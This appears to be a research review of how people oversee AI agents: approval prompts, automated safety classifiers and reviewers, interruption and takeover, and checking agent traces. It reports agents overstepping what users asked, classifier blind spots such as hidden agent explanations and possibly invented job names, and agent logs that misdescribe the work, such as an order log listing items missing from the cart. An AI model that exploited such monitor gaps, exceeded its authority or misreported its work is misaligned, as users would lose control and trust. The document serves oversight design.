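Compulsory checks were the basis of Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company sorted tasks and actions by how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could reverse it. This produced three kinds of restriction:

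- **Confirmation.** Operator asked before it finalised an action such as a purchase, an email or the deletion of a calendar event.
- **Supervision.** On certain websites, such as email services, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page.
- **Refusal.** Operator declined tasks such as bank transfers and stock trades.

Fixed tiers are easy to explain, and users can learn what to expect. They depend on the possible loss (L in the cost rule) and mostly ignore the chance of a mistake (p). A reminder emailed to oneself would therefore trigger the same prompt as a message to a whole company.

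OpenAI estimated the chance of a mistake by running Operator without its safeguards on 100 typical tasks. Operator made 13 errors, eight of which a user could reverse within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: an email sent to the wrong person, two cases of labels removed from many emails at once, a medication reminder set for the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. If 5% of tasks go wrong in these more serious ways, an approval prompt that costs $0.50 is worth its cost when the possible loss exceeds $10, assuming the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, the threshold rises to about $74.

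The software around an agent usually enforces confirmation prompts, but OpenAI trained Operator's model to ask for confirmation itself, so it could fail to ask. Across 607 test tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases that called for confirmation, on average. OpenAI (2025) reported 94% for a version built on its newer o3 model, and 100% for the financial transactions in the test. These figures don't show how often Operator asked unnecessarily.

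OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. The agent asks for confirmation in 92% of cases, so the estimate seems to assume that people notice nearly every mistake when asked. If they noticed three quarters of them, the reduction would be about 69%. People might easily miss the wrong date on a medication reminder if the prompt only asks whether to save it.

### A judge for ambiguous actions

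Fixed categories work poorly for an action like clicking, which can open a menu or buy a plane ticket. Magentic-UI's Action Guard therefore adds a model that looks at the context. The developer first gives every type of action one of three labels:

| Label | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The user has to approve it |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | A language model judges whether the user has to approve it |
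| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | It runs at once |

Users can also list the websites that the agent may visit, and it needs approval to go anywhere else.

This arrangement limits the damage from a bad judgement, because the judge can't let an upload through without a prompt. But the labels measure whether someone can reverse an action, not how much harm it would do. Uploading a holiday photo to one's own account is a small risk, while reading a confidential file can be a serious one even though it changes nothing.

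Some participants in the study by Mozannar and colleagues saw no need to approve additions to a shopping cart, and the cost rule supports their view. But we can't tell from their opinions how many risky clicks the judge allowed without asking.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic describes three routes that an action can take in auto mode:

1. Reading, searching and other actions that can't change anything run at once, as do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
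2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because developers can review them later through version control, which records every change.
3. A classifier checks everything else, including terminal commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

Auto mode suspends broad rules such as "allow everything that starts with python", because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

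The classifier works in two stages. A fast yes-or-no filter blocks when in doubt, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter has flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the filter alone missed 6.6%, and the two stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true figure for both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These results come from an early version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since changed.

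In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it could treat a user's request for Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force push, a command that can overwrite a shared project's history, even though the request doesn't authorise one.

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the results of earlier actions. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

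When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, approving the next action turns auto mode back on. In an unattended run, the blocked action doesn't happen and Claude continues with the rest of its work.

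This fallback passes the decision from a fairly reliable reviewer to one that may be much less reliable. It makes sense only if the user has information that the classifier lacks. Anthropic explains that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier is missing information about the user's systems, which the user may well have. But a tired user could approve the action just to get the agent moving, so the prompt should at least show why the classifier blocked it.

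Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can also write "deny" rules, which apply before the classifier checks an action and which nobody can override. Anthropic therefore recommends them for actions that must never run.

A user can also set a limit in conversation, for example by telling Claude not to publish any changes before a review. The classifier then blocks such actions even if its standard rules allow them. But it rereads the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. A deny rule still applies after the conversation is shortened. For actions that users want to decide on case by case, an "ask" rule keeps the permission prompt even in auto mode.

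### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent has no network access by default and can usually change only the files in its workspace. It needs approval to go beyond these limits. Auto-review sends those requests to a separate reviewing agent instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the denied actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three, so the user answered three requests instead of 720.

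The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that staff had approved. It caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent overstepped, for example by weakening security or deleting something permanently. The 90.3% isn't directly comparable with the 83% that Claude's classifier caught, because the classifier was tested on real cases, which may be harder to recognise.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and the results of its earlier actions. This gives the reviewer more context than Claude's classifier has, but also more material that could persuade it. After three denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the current round of work instead of returning to ordinary prompts. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer considers that approval and can still refuse.

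Auto-review does not check what the agent does inside the sandbox, so its effectiveness depends on how well the boundary is set. If auto-review receives too many routine requests, OpenAI advises users to adjust the boundary first, for example by adding a folder the agent often needs. OpenAI restricts its own staff's use of Codex in a similar way. Its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

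The four systems divide the work between software and people as follows.

| System | Runs without review | A model decides | A person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (2025) | Most browsing | When to ask for confirmation | Purchases, emails, deletions |
| Magentic-UI | Scrolling and similar actions | Whether a click needs approval | Uploads, websites outside the user's list |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Reading, edits within the project | Terminal commands, web requests | Actions with an "ask" rule, or any action after repeated blocks |
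| Codex, Auto-review | Actions inside the sandbox | Requests to leave the sandbox | Use of desktop apps, or cases where the agent stops to ask |

### When the agent asks for help

With a permission prompt, the user has to spot a mistake. An agent can also ask for something it doesn't know, such as the user's budget, and people answer these questions much more reliably. In the Magentic-UI study, for example, the agent assumed that one participant lived outside Washington state when it calculated aquarium prices. The participant could have corrected this immediately if asked. In the cost rule, d is close to 1 for such questions, so they are worth asking even when the risk of a mistake is fairly small.

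Five of the 12 participants wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague, although many had complained about unnecessary approvals. One said an agent looking for a restaurant should ask about their budget and whether they were vegan. Two preferred to get several questions at once instead of one at a time.

Magentic-UI, by contrast, is designed to interrupt people as little as possible, so its Orchestrator turns to the other agents first. Mozannar and colleagues based this rule on informal testing, since nobody has data on the right moment to interrupt.

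In a test of Magentic-UI on the GAIA benchmark, adding a simulated user with a human-written solution plan raised the completion rate from 30.3% to 51.9%, a gain of about 35 tasks. However, the simulated user also supplied the final answer whenever Magentic-UI had none, which happened in about 29 tasks (18%). If all those answers were right, they would account for roughly four fifths of the gain. In another 6% of tasks, the simulated user accidentally revealed the answer.

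Another simulated user ran on a stronger model but had no solution plan. With its help, Magentic-UI completed 42.6% of the tasks and asked for help in 4.3% of them. The weaker model with the plan was therefore more useful than the stronger model without it. This suggests that agents should ask people mainly for knowledge about the task, though few real users would have a complete solution plan.

Claude Code's auto mode goes further than Magentic-UI in avoiding interruptions. Claude asks clarifying questions only when the user's request or a saved set of instructions calls for them. This suits long unattended tasks, but it removes the questions people are best at answering along with the prompts they tend to approve by reflex.

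### Automated review or fewer, better prompts

In the comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%), which appears to favour automated review. Anthropic found this gap at every level of severity it tested.

However, nobody reported what share of auto-mode and manual sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be equally common in both.

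Users also chose their own mode, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so manual sessions may have involved more valuable systems and more chances for serious harm. This would make auto mode look safer than it is. But auto mode also allows longer tasks, which give the agent more opportunities to do damage, and this would make auto mode look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic could settle the question by randomly assigning modes for similar work and counting harm per task.

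The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests. The most active developers may be more likely to choose auto mode.

The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence because the automated reviewer judged the same commands as the people and caught 89% of them. Automated review is also cheap enough to use on actions that would never justify interrupting a person. If a check costs one cent, it is worth running on a $200 action that has a 0.006% chance of being unwanted.

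Developers can also improve an automated reviewer and test it again. After the safety organisation Apollo Research found weaknesses in auto mode, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested the updated classifier on new cases that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the cases the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

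An automated reviewer still has to avoid false alarms, because people switch off checks that get in their way. OpenAI therefore accepted a slightly lower catch rate for its automated code reviewer.

The main alternative is to show fewer prompts with better information. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, stating the consequence raised the catch rate from 45.0% to 75.8% but doubled the time per decision. If the short prompt costs $0.50, the detailed one costs about $1. For a possible loss of $200, neither prompt is worth showing when the chance of an unwanted action is below about 0.6%. The short prompt is better between about 0.6% and 0.8%, and the detailed one is better above that. A product could therefore drop the prompts for its safest actions and use the time saved to explain the risky ones in more detail. But people may read detailed prompts less carefully when nearly every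 request is harmless.

Automated review could help by filtering out harmless requests. In the Codex example, the user sees three requests out of 10,000 actions, and a reviewer has already objected to each one. A user who knows this has more reason to read carefully than one who has just approved 50 harmless commands. This is a plausible advantage of combining the two approaches, but none of these evaluations measured how well people decide such cases.

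A human check is harder to justify for ordinary actions that the automated reviewer has already approved. The testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the reviewer missed. At that rate, a prompt that costs $0.50 is worthwhile for a $200 action only if the action still has at least a 4.8% chance of being unwanted after the reviewer approves it.

The result changes when a mistake could be very expensive. If an action could do $200,000 of damage to a live system, a $20 review that catches only 5% of mistakes is still worthwhile once the remaining risk exceeds about 0.2%. An engineer who knows the system and takes time to decide would probably catch much more than 5%. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes personally is therefore consistent with its decision to automate most other approvals.

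## Watching, interrupting and taking over

Some mistakes appear only after the user has accepted the plan and approved the risky actions. To correct one while the agent is still working, the user has to get through several steps:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Pause the agent.
3. Find out the current state of the task, including what the agent has already done.
4. Correct the agent with a message, or take over and do part of the work.
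5. Hand the task back.
6. Check that the agent has registered what changed.

A pause button helps users interrupt an agent, but not watch it or take over from it. For example, a user may see an agent booking a train for the wrong day, pause it and correct the date on the website. If the agent's plan still contains the old date, the agent may change the date back when it resumes.

### Taking over and handing back

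Magentic-UI has a control for most of these steps. An attentive user watching its live browser can see that the agent is about to click the wrong thing. The user can then pause the agent, or take control immediately by clicking in the browser. The interface then displays a notice that the user is in control and should tell the agent about any changes. The agent resumes when the user sends a message in the chat.

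Because the user and the agent share one browser, a user without the notice might start typing while the agent is still clicking, or wait for an agent that is waiting for them.

In Mozannar and colleagues' 12-person study, eight participants used these controls because the agent was slow, and seven because it seemed to have made a mistake. In one case, it had looked up Monday prices after the participant asked for a weekend day. Better models would make both reasons less common. Other reasons would remain even if the agent made no mistakes. Some participants took over to make a choice themselves, and two wanted full control over sensitive information such as passwords.

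Handing control back to the agent worked less well, since it ignored plan changes from three participants. One possible cause, given the design, is that the Orchestrator continues with the old plan if it doesn't recognise that a user's change calls for a new one. A short confirmation after each hand-back, such as "New date: 14 May. I will search for trains again", would let the user catch this before the agent does more work.

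An agent can also keep track of a user's changes by recording them. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, describe a tool for designing web agents in which the pause button also starts tracking the user's actions. When the user presses "Resume", the agent continues from the current page. The user doesn't have to describe every click, but the agent doesn't learn the reasons for the clicks. If a user replaces oat milk with soy milk in one drink, the agent can't tell whether to do the same for the rest of the order.

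The kind of change matters too. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a test of how web agents handle interruptions, distinguishes additions, revisions and retractions. If a user asks for a hotel with a pool and later drops that requirement, the agent may already have excluded cheaper hotels without one. It then has to repeat the search as well as remove the requirement from its instructions.

### Different habits of intervention

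People differ in how often they step in and whether they give control back. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent. Everyone did the same ten tasks and chose another ten themselves.

Users intervened when the agent made a mistake, got stuck in a loop or struggled with awkward page elements such as drop-down menus. They also intervened over preferences they had not stated. For example, users asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, and only realised they cared about the brand when they saw what the agent was doing. A plan review would probably miss such preferences, because users don't yet know they have them.

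The researchers calculated a "handback rate", the share of interventions after which the agent took at least one more action. They used this rate, along with the frequency, amount and timing of each person's interventions, to sort the participants into four groups.

| Group | When they intervened | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | The agent did most tasks from start to finish |
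| Takeover | Rarely, and usually late | They tended to finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, and relatively late | Control passed back and forth |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | They consistently handed control back |

The four groups are a useful description, but they aren't proof that there are four types of user. The researchers set the number of groups, and 20 people are too few to test whether another number would fit better. A low handback rate also may not mean distrust, since a person who steps in at the last step has nothing left to hand back.

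Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a person would intervene, so that the agent could ask at that moment. Users rated these agents 36.8% more useful. However, the models learn from when people did intervene, which may not be when they should have. If people routinely miss a certain kind of error, the agent will continue without asking when it makes one.

### Stopping, undoing and repairing

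Pausing an agent prevents further actions but doesn't undo completed ones. Suppose an agent updates a price list in a shared document and starts emailing it to 40 customers, and the user notices a wrong price after ten emails have gone out. The user then has three different tasks.

| | The document | The emails |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopping** | The agent makes no more edits, but the wrong price is still there | The other 30 customers get nothing, but ten already have the wrong price |
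| **Undoing** | The user restores the previous version | The user can't recall emails that customers have received |
| **Repairing** | The user corrects the price | The user sends the ten customers a correction |

A button labelled "Cancel" could mean any of these. If it only stops the agent, the interface should list what the agent has already done and mark which actions the user can undo.

Designers can also arrange the work so that fewer mistakes need repair. Four techniques are common:

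- **Drafts.** The agent writes the emails but leaves them unsent until the user has looked at them.
- **Dry runs.** The software lists what an action would do, such as the 40 addresses and the attachment, without doing it.
- **Checkpoints.** The software saves a copy of the current state, for example before the agent edits the document.
- **Rollback.** The software returns to a checkpoint and discards what happened after it.

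A dry run can go out of date. If a colleague adds a customer to the list after the user has checked it, the agent will send an email that the dry run did not show. Agents that work by clicking face the same risk over shorter periods. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that even a short delay between looking at a screen and clicking on it can cause an error if the screen changes. Replacing clicks with direct commands often makes an agent's actions easier to log, but a single command can usually do more damage than a click.

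Rollback restores only what the checkpoint contains. Restoring a document doesn't recall emails the agent has sent, and it may delete edits that a colleague made in the meantime. The software also has to restore the agent's record of the task, or the agent may treat the discarded work as finished. Magentic-UI regularly saves the internal state of its agents so that users can resume a session later, but restoring this state would not cancel a booking on an outside website.

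Four of the 12 participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there, especially when the error happened while they weren't watching. Starting again would repeat the correct work with an agent that most of them already found slow, and correcting only the final answer could leave errors in other results that depended on the faulty step. Rerunning is simple if the later steps only read web pages and added up prices. If a later step placed an order, the software has to cancel the order first or warn the user that the agent may place it twice.

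Most agent actions are easier to reverse than a sent email. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, based on 998,481 actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. Claude made the classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether some of the actions were only tests. Even a rate this low can affect many long tasks. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the probability that a task with 200 actions included at least one would be

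$$1 - 0.992^{200} \approx 0.80$$

Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so fewer tasks are likely to include one than if these actions were spread evenly. Even so, a product that can undo 99% of actions may be unable to fully undo a large share of its long tasks.

### What a live display should show

People have to follow what an agent is doing to intervene in time. Liang and colleagues asked 14 employees of a technology company to design an agent for ordering from a coffee chain's website. The participants then ran their designs on the real site, using a real account. They could show or hide each action's name, its description and the agent's reasoning, and could highlight each button before the agent clicked it.

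Showing too much or too little of the agent's activity caused problems. One participant displayed everything and got "way too much text". Another hid the highlights and the action messages, and didn't notice that the agent had put four croissants in the cart. A third showed only the names of actions. When the agent searched for drinks with oat milk by opening one menu category after another, this participant couldn't work out the agent's strategy or judge whether it was working.

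Even people who were watching closely had difficulty keeping up:

- Seven of the 14 lost track of whether the agent was running, had stopped, had hit an error or was waiting for them.
- Seven missed quick actions, such as adding items to the cart.
- Seven paused the agent just to have time to read.
- Only one used pause and resume to steer the agent towards better actions.

These participants had an unfamiliar design tool and only 30 minutes, which may have made the task harder. But they were testing agents they had just designed, so they had more reason to pay attention than most users do. They often used pause to help them read, which suggests that designers should offer a slower speed or a replay. Liang and colleagues recommend studying both.

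The agent's text can be wrong, so more of it would not solve the problem. One participant asked for a large latte, and the agent added a medium one but described it as large. A cart list that stayed on screen would have revealed both this mistake and the extra croissants. For monitoring, it therefore seems better to show the state of the task directly and keep the agent's account as a supplement.

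### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested whether watching an agent protects people from manipulation. They built 16 websites, each with one "dark pattern", a design that pushes visitors into a choice they might not want. One site had a pre-ticked box that gave consent to share personal data.

Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing the other eight. They did not know that the study was about manipulation. Letting a recording play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

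People avoided more of the manipulative designs when they watched Operator, but much of the improvement may have come from Operator itself. In an earlier test without supervision, it avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask the user at the other five. The figures below are simple averages of the rates in the paper.

| Websites | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when watching Operator |
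|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 72% | 85% |
| The 11 where Operator avoided the manipulation by itself | 90% | 98% |
| The five where Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

If the recordings showed the same behaviour, participants could have avoided all 11 of the first group by letting the video play. In the other five, which depended on the person's judgement, people did better than they did alone but still fell for the manipulation almost half the time. So even when an agent asks at the right moment, the person may still make a bad decision.

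The paper states that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, but its results show that they were less likely in ten, equally likely in four and more likely in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could shift a rate by nine percentage points.

Some of the improvement came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Stopping could protect them from manipulation they hadn't recognised, but it left the task unfinished.

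Watching also narrowed people's attention. When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, participants answered "no" 66% of the time after watching the agent and 59% of the time after working alone. One explained that the agent had picked a product and that they "did not even see other ones." Eight participants described switching between the agent's text and the browser, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Tang and colleagues suggest putting highlights and short status notes on the web page so that people would not have to switch, but they did not test this.

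Participants watched recordings, so the study covers noticing and stopping but not taking over from the agent or handing control back. The recordings also left out the long waits during which users of a live agent may look away. Operator's watch mode for sensitive websites can keep a user on the page, but it can't ensure that they notice a ticked box.

### How much developers watch

In everyday work, people may hardly watch AI agents at all. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers put effort into setting up the agent, planning with it and reviewing the result. They rarely watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative.

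This was partly sensible because they divided projects into small tasks that the agent finished quickly, so they lost little by waiting for the result. The same habit would be much riskier in a task that runs for an hour.

When they did suspect a problem, it was usually because of an indirect sign, such as an unusually long run or conversation. One developer said that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent "starts doing random things". Tests of Magentic-UI give some support for treating a long run as a warning. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, failed tasks took a median of 237 seconds, compared with 114 for successful ones. But a long run may just mean the task is hard, and an agent that makes a quick mistake and carries on gives no such warning.

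Correcting the agent while it worked was also unreliable. One developer found that it didn't "get back on track" after new instructions, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started over. This resembles the complaints in Magentic-UI about ignored changes. If restarting works better than redirecting, agent developers should make restarting easy, for example with checkpoints. Agents have improved since these interviews, but the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues still usefully describes what people do when redirection fails.

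Logs from a much larger group show a similar preference for reacting afterwards. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one request and the agent's work on it. In 45.7% of turns, they pushed back only after the agent had stopped, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure.

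A language model classified the pushback, so that figure is approximate, and people who publish their sessions may not be typical. For most turns, waiting is reasonable. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic, and a user could spend that long just working out what the agent is doing. But in the data from Baumann and colleagues, one turn in a thousand lasted almost an hour or more, long enough for an early mistake to spoil later work.

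### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's autonomy report describes how users' supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs attention. The rise in interruptions fits this explanation well, because users who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less.

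They don't show that experienced users catch the agent's mistakes, however. Many interruptions have nothing to do with mistakes. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common were:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
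| The user wanted to do the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they do so to add context or correct something in about 3% of turns (32% of the 9% they interrupt). Nobody knows how many turns contained a mistake that the user should have stopped. These users may be catching most of the mistakes if 4% of turns contained one, but if 30% did, they miss at least nine out of ten while the agent is working.

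Experience may not cause the change, either. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that Claude Code's default settings at the time pushed new users towards manual approval. People who reached 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Because Anthropic reports the two trends separately, some of the extra interruptions could have come from sessions in which users still approved actions by hand.

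Users may also interrupt less because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An interruption rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent made mistakes. A better test would be to plant a known error partway through an automatically approved session and record whether the user stopped the agent before the error caused damage. Anthropic later planted errors in this way with permission prompts.

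An agent can take some of the burden off the user by stopping itself. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Baumann and colleagues report that coding agents rarely stop to ask. The two studies cover different users and products, and neither shows whether the agents asked at the right moments. An agent won't ask about a misunderstanding it hasn't detected, so users still need a way to notice the problem themselves.

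### The comparison with automated driving

Researchers study a similar problem in automated driving. Some cars drive themselves under certain conditions, but the driver must take over when those conditions end. In a typical simulator experiment, the driver does something else until a warning sounds, and the researchers measure how soon the driver takes control and how well they then drive. A driver who grabs the wheel quickly may still drive badly because they don't know what is in the next lane. Likewise, a user who presses pause promptly may not understand what the agent has done, so studies of agents should also measure how well users correct them.

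The analogy fails on time pressure, because a car keeps moving while the driver works out what is happening, but most software agents can wait unless they are halfway through sending messages or face a deadline. Designers of agents can therefore focus less on reaction time and more on helping the user understand the situation during the pause.

But a paused agent can also be harder to understand than a car. A driver can see much of what they need to know through the windscreen. The user of an agent may need to know which files it changed an hour ago and which messages it sent, and the current screen may show none of this.

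Handing control back to a software agent also differs from handing it back to a car. When a driver switches the automation on again, the car can continue mainly from what its sensors detect on the road. A software agent also needs information about what the user changed and why, and much of that may not be visible on the page.

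## Checking what the agent did

People who do something else while an agent works have to judge the result from the record it leaves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people do this in three studies of Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

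### What a trace contains

A trace is the record of an agent's steps, explanations and screenshots that the user can see. In Magentic-UI, it contains:

- the steps of the plan
- a description of each action and the reason for it
- a summary of each group of actions
- screenshots, which the user can open from an icon next to the related action
- the final answer, with a short account of how the agent reached it.

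A reviewer can miss an error even when the trace is complete. The error may be a single line in a long text, or something the agent failed to do, which a list of actions doesn't show. The agent's descriptions can also be wrong.

All of this happened in the first study, which used the same 12 sessions as the Magentic-UI user study described earlier. Among the attempts that participants completed, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of 12 aquarium calculations were wrong. In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetiser section. In the wrong pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which listed all three items as added, but the cart contained only two.

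### How one estimated price spoils an answer

The family in the aquarium task had two adults and two children, aged five and two. If A, C and T are the daily prices for an adult, the older child and the younger child, and M is the total price of the annual passes, the saving over four visits is

$$4(2A + C + T) - M$$

Suppose the passes cost $300, an adult ticket costs $40, the five-year-old's ticket costs $28 and the two-year-old gets in free (the prices are invented). The passes save the family $132. If the agent can't find the five-year-old's price and estimates it at $20, it reports a saving of $100. The arithmetic is correct and the total looks plausible, but the family would need that ticket four times, so the $8 error lowers the reported saving by about a quarter.

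The most common error was an estimated price for a child, which occurred in six attempts. Only three of the participants affected noticed it, and none of those three reached the right answer.

The right answer also depended on details the question left open. Prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation: the average price, the highest price, or weekend prices only. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

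Nine of the 12 participants found the trace wordy, repetitive or hard to connect to meaningful steps. Four focused on the final result, and another four looked further only if something in it seemed wrong. People who check this way have no reason to open the trace when the result looks plausible.

### A flowchart, a cited summary or a checklist

In the second study, the researchers replaced the long list of steps with three kinds of summary, which they made by hand:

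- **Flowchart.** Boxes and arrows showed the agent's main actions in order.
- **Cited summary.** A short text justified the answer, and its underlined phrases opened the relevant screenshots.
- **Specification.** A checklist showed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For a train ticket on a Friday, one requirement would be that the search covered Friday trains.

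Participants imagined returning to a finished task and had to decide whether the answer was correct. They did three tasks with each design, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. The full trace was always available.

| Measure | Flowchart | Cited summary | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers identified | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |
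| Average preference rank (1 is best, 4 is worst) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each design had its own tasks, so the specification may have done best partly because its two wrong answers were easier to spot. After the study had begun, the researchers also decided to accept "insufficient information" as a correct response for some tasks. The results were a reasonable basis for choosing a design to develop further, but they don't show that checklists work better than flowcharts.

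Participants ranked the original trace last for preference (3.00), but those who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first because of its detail.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Six participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". This kind of check tests the agent's method but not how well the agent carried it out. For example, looking up prices on the official website and multiplying them by the number of visits is a sensible method, but the answer will be wrong if the agent misreads a price. A flowchart encourages this kind of check because it shows the method but leaves out most of the details.

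The presence of evidence had a similar effect. One participant accepted a wrong answer because "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others believed they had checked thoroughly but had not opened every screenshot.

Judging the process is still a useful shortcut, since a bad method usually gives a bad answer. Six participants found errors or gaps this way. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, although the task required it. Another compared the agent's steps with the ones they would have taken, and looked more closely where the two differed. The order of the steps also matters, because an early mistake casts doubt on everything that depends on it.

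People therefore wanted to see the process when the specification left it out. They opened the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited summary. But the specification had a clear advantage for one participant, who had found the other two designs overconfident, because it showed what the agent had been unable to find.

### Connecting the checklist to the trace

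For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking an icon next to a requirement or assumption scrolled to the relevant text or screenshot and highlighted it. The interface also linked to the original web pages. For the aquarium task, such a display could look like this:

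| Item | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: daily price for adults | Met | Screenshot of the ticket page |
| Requirement: daily price for the five-year-old | Unknown | The step where the agent estimated a price |
| Requirement: price of annual passes | Met | Screenshot of the membership page |
| Assumption: the family lives outside Washington | – | The unticked residency box |
| Assumption: all visits are on Mondays | – | The date on the ticket page |

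Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the averages in the paper.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers identified | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
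| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants who found an error did so about 41 seconds sooner with the new interface (g = −0.65), but the 95% confidence interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero. Overall accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). The small gain came entirely from participants accepting two more correct answers, while the share of errors they caught stayed at 54%.

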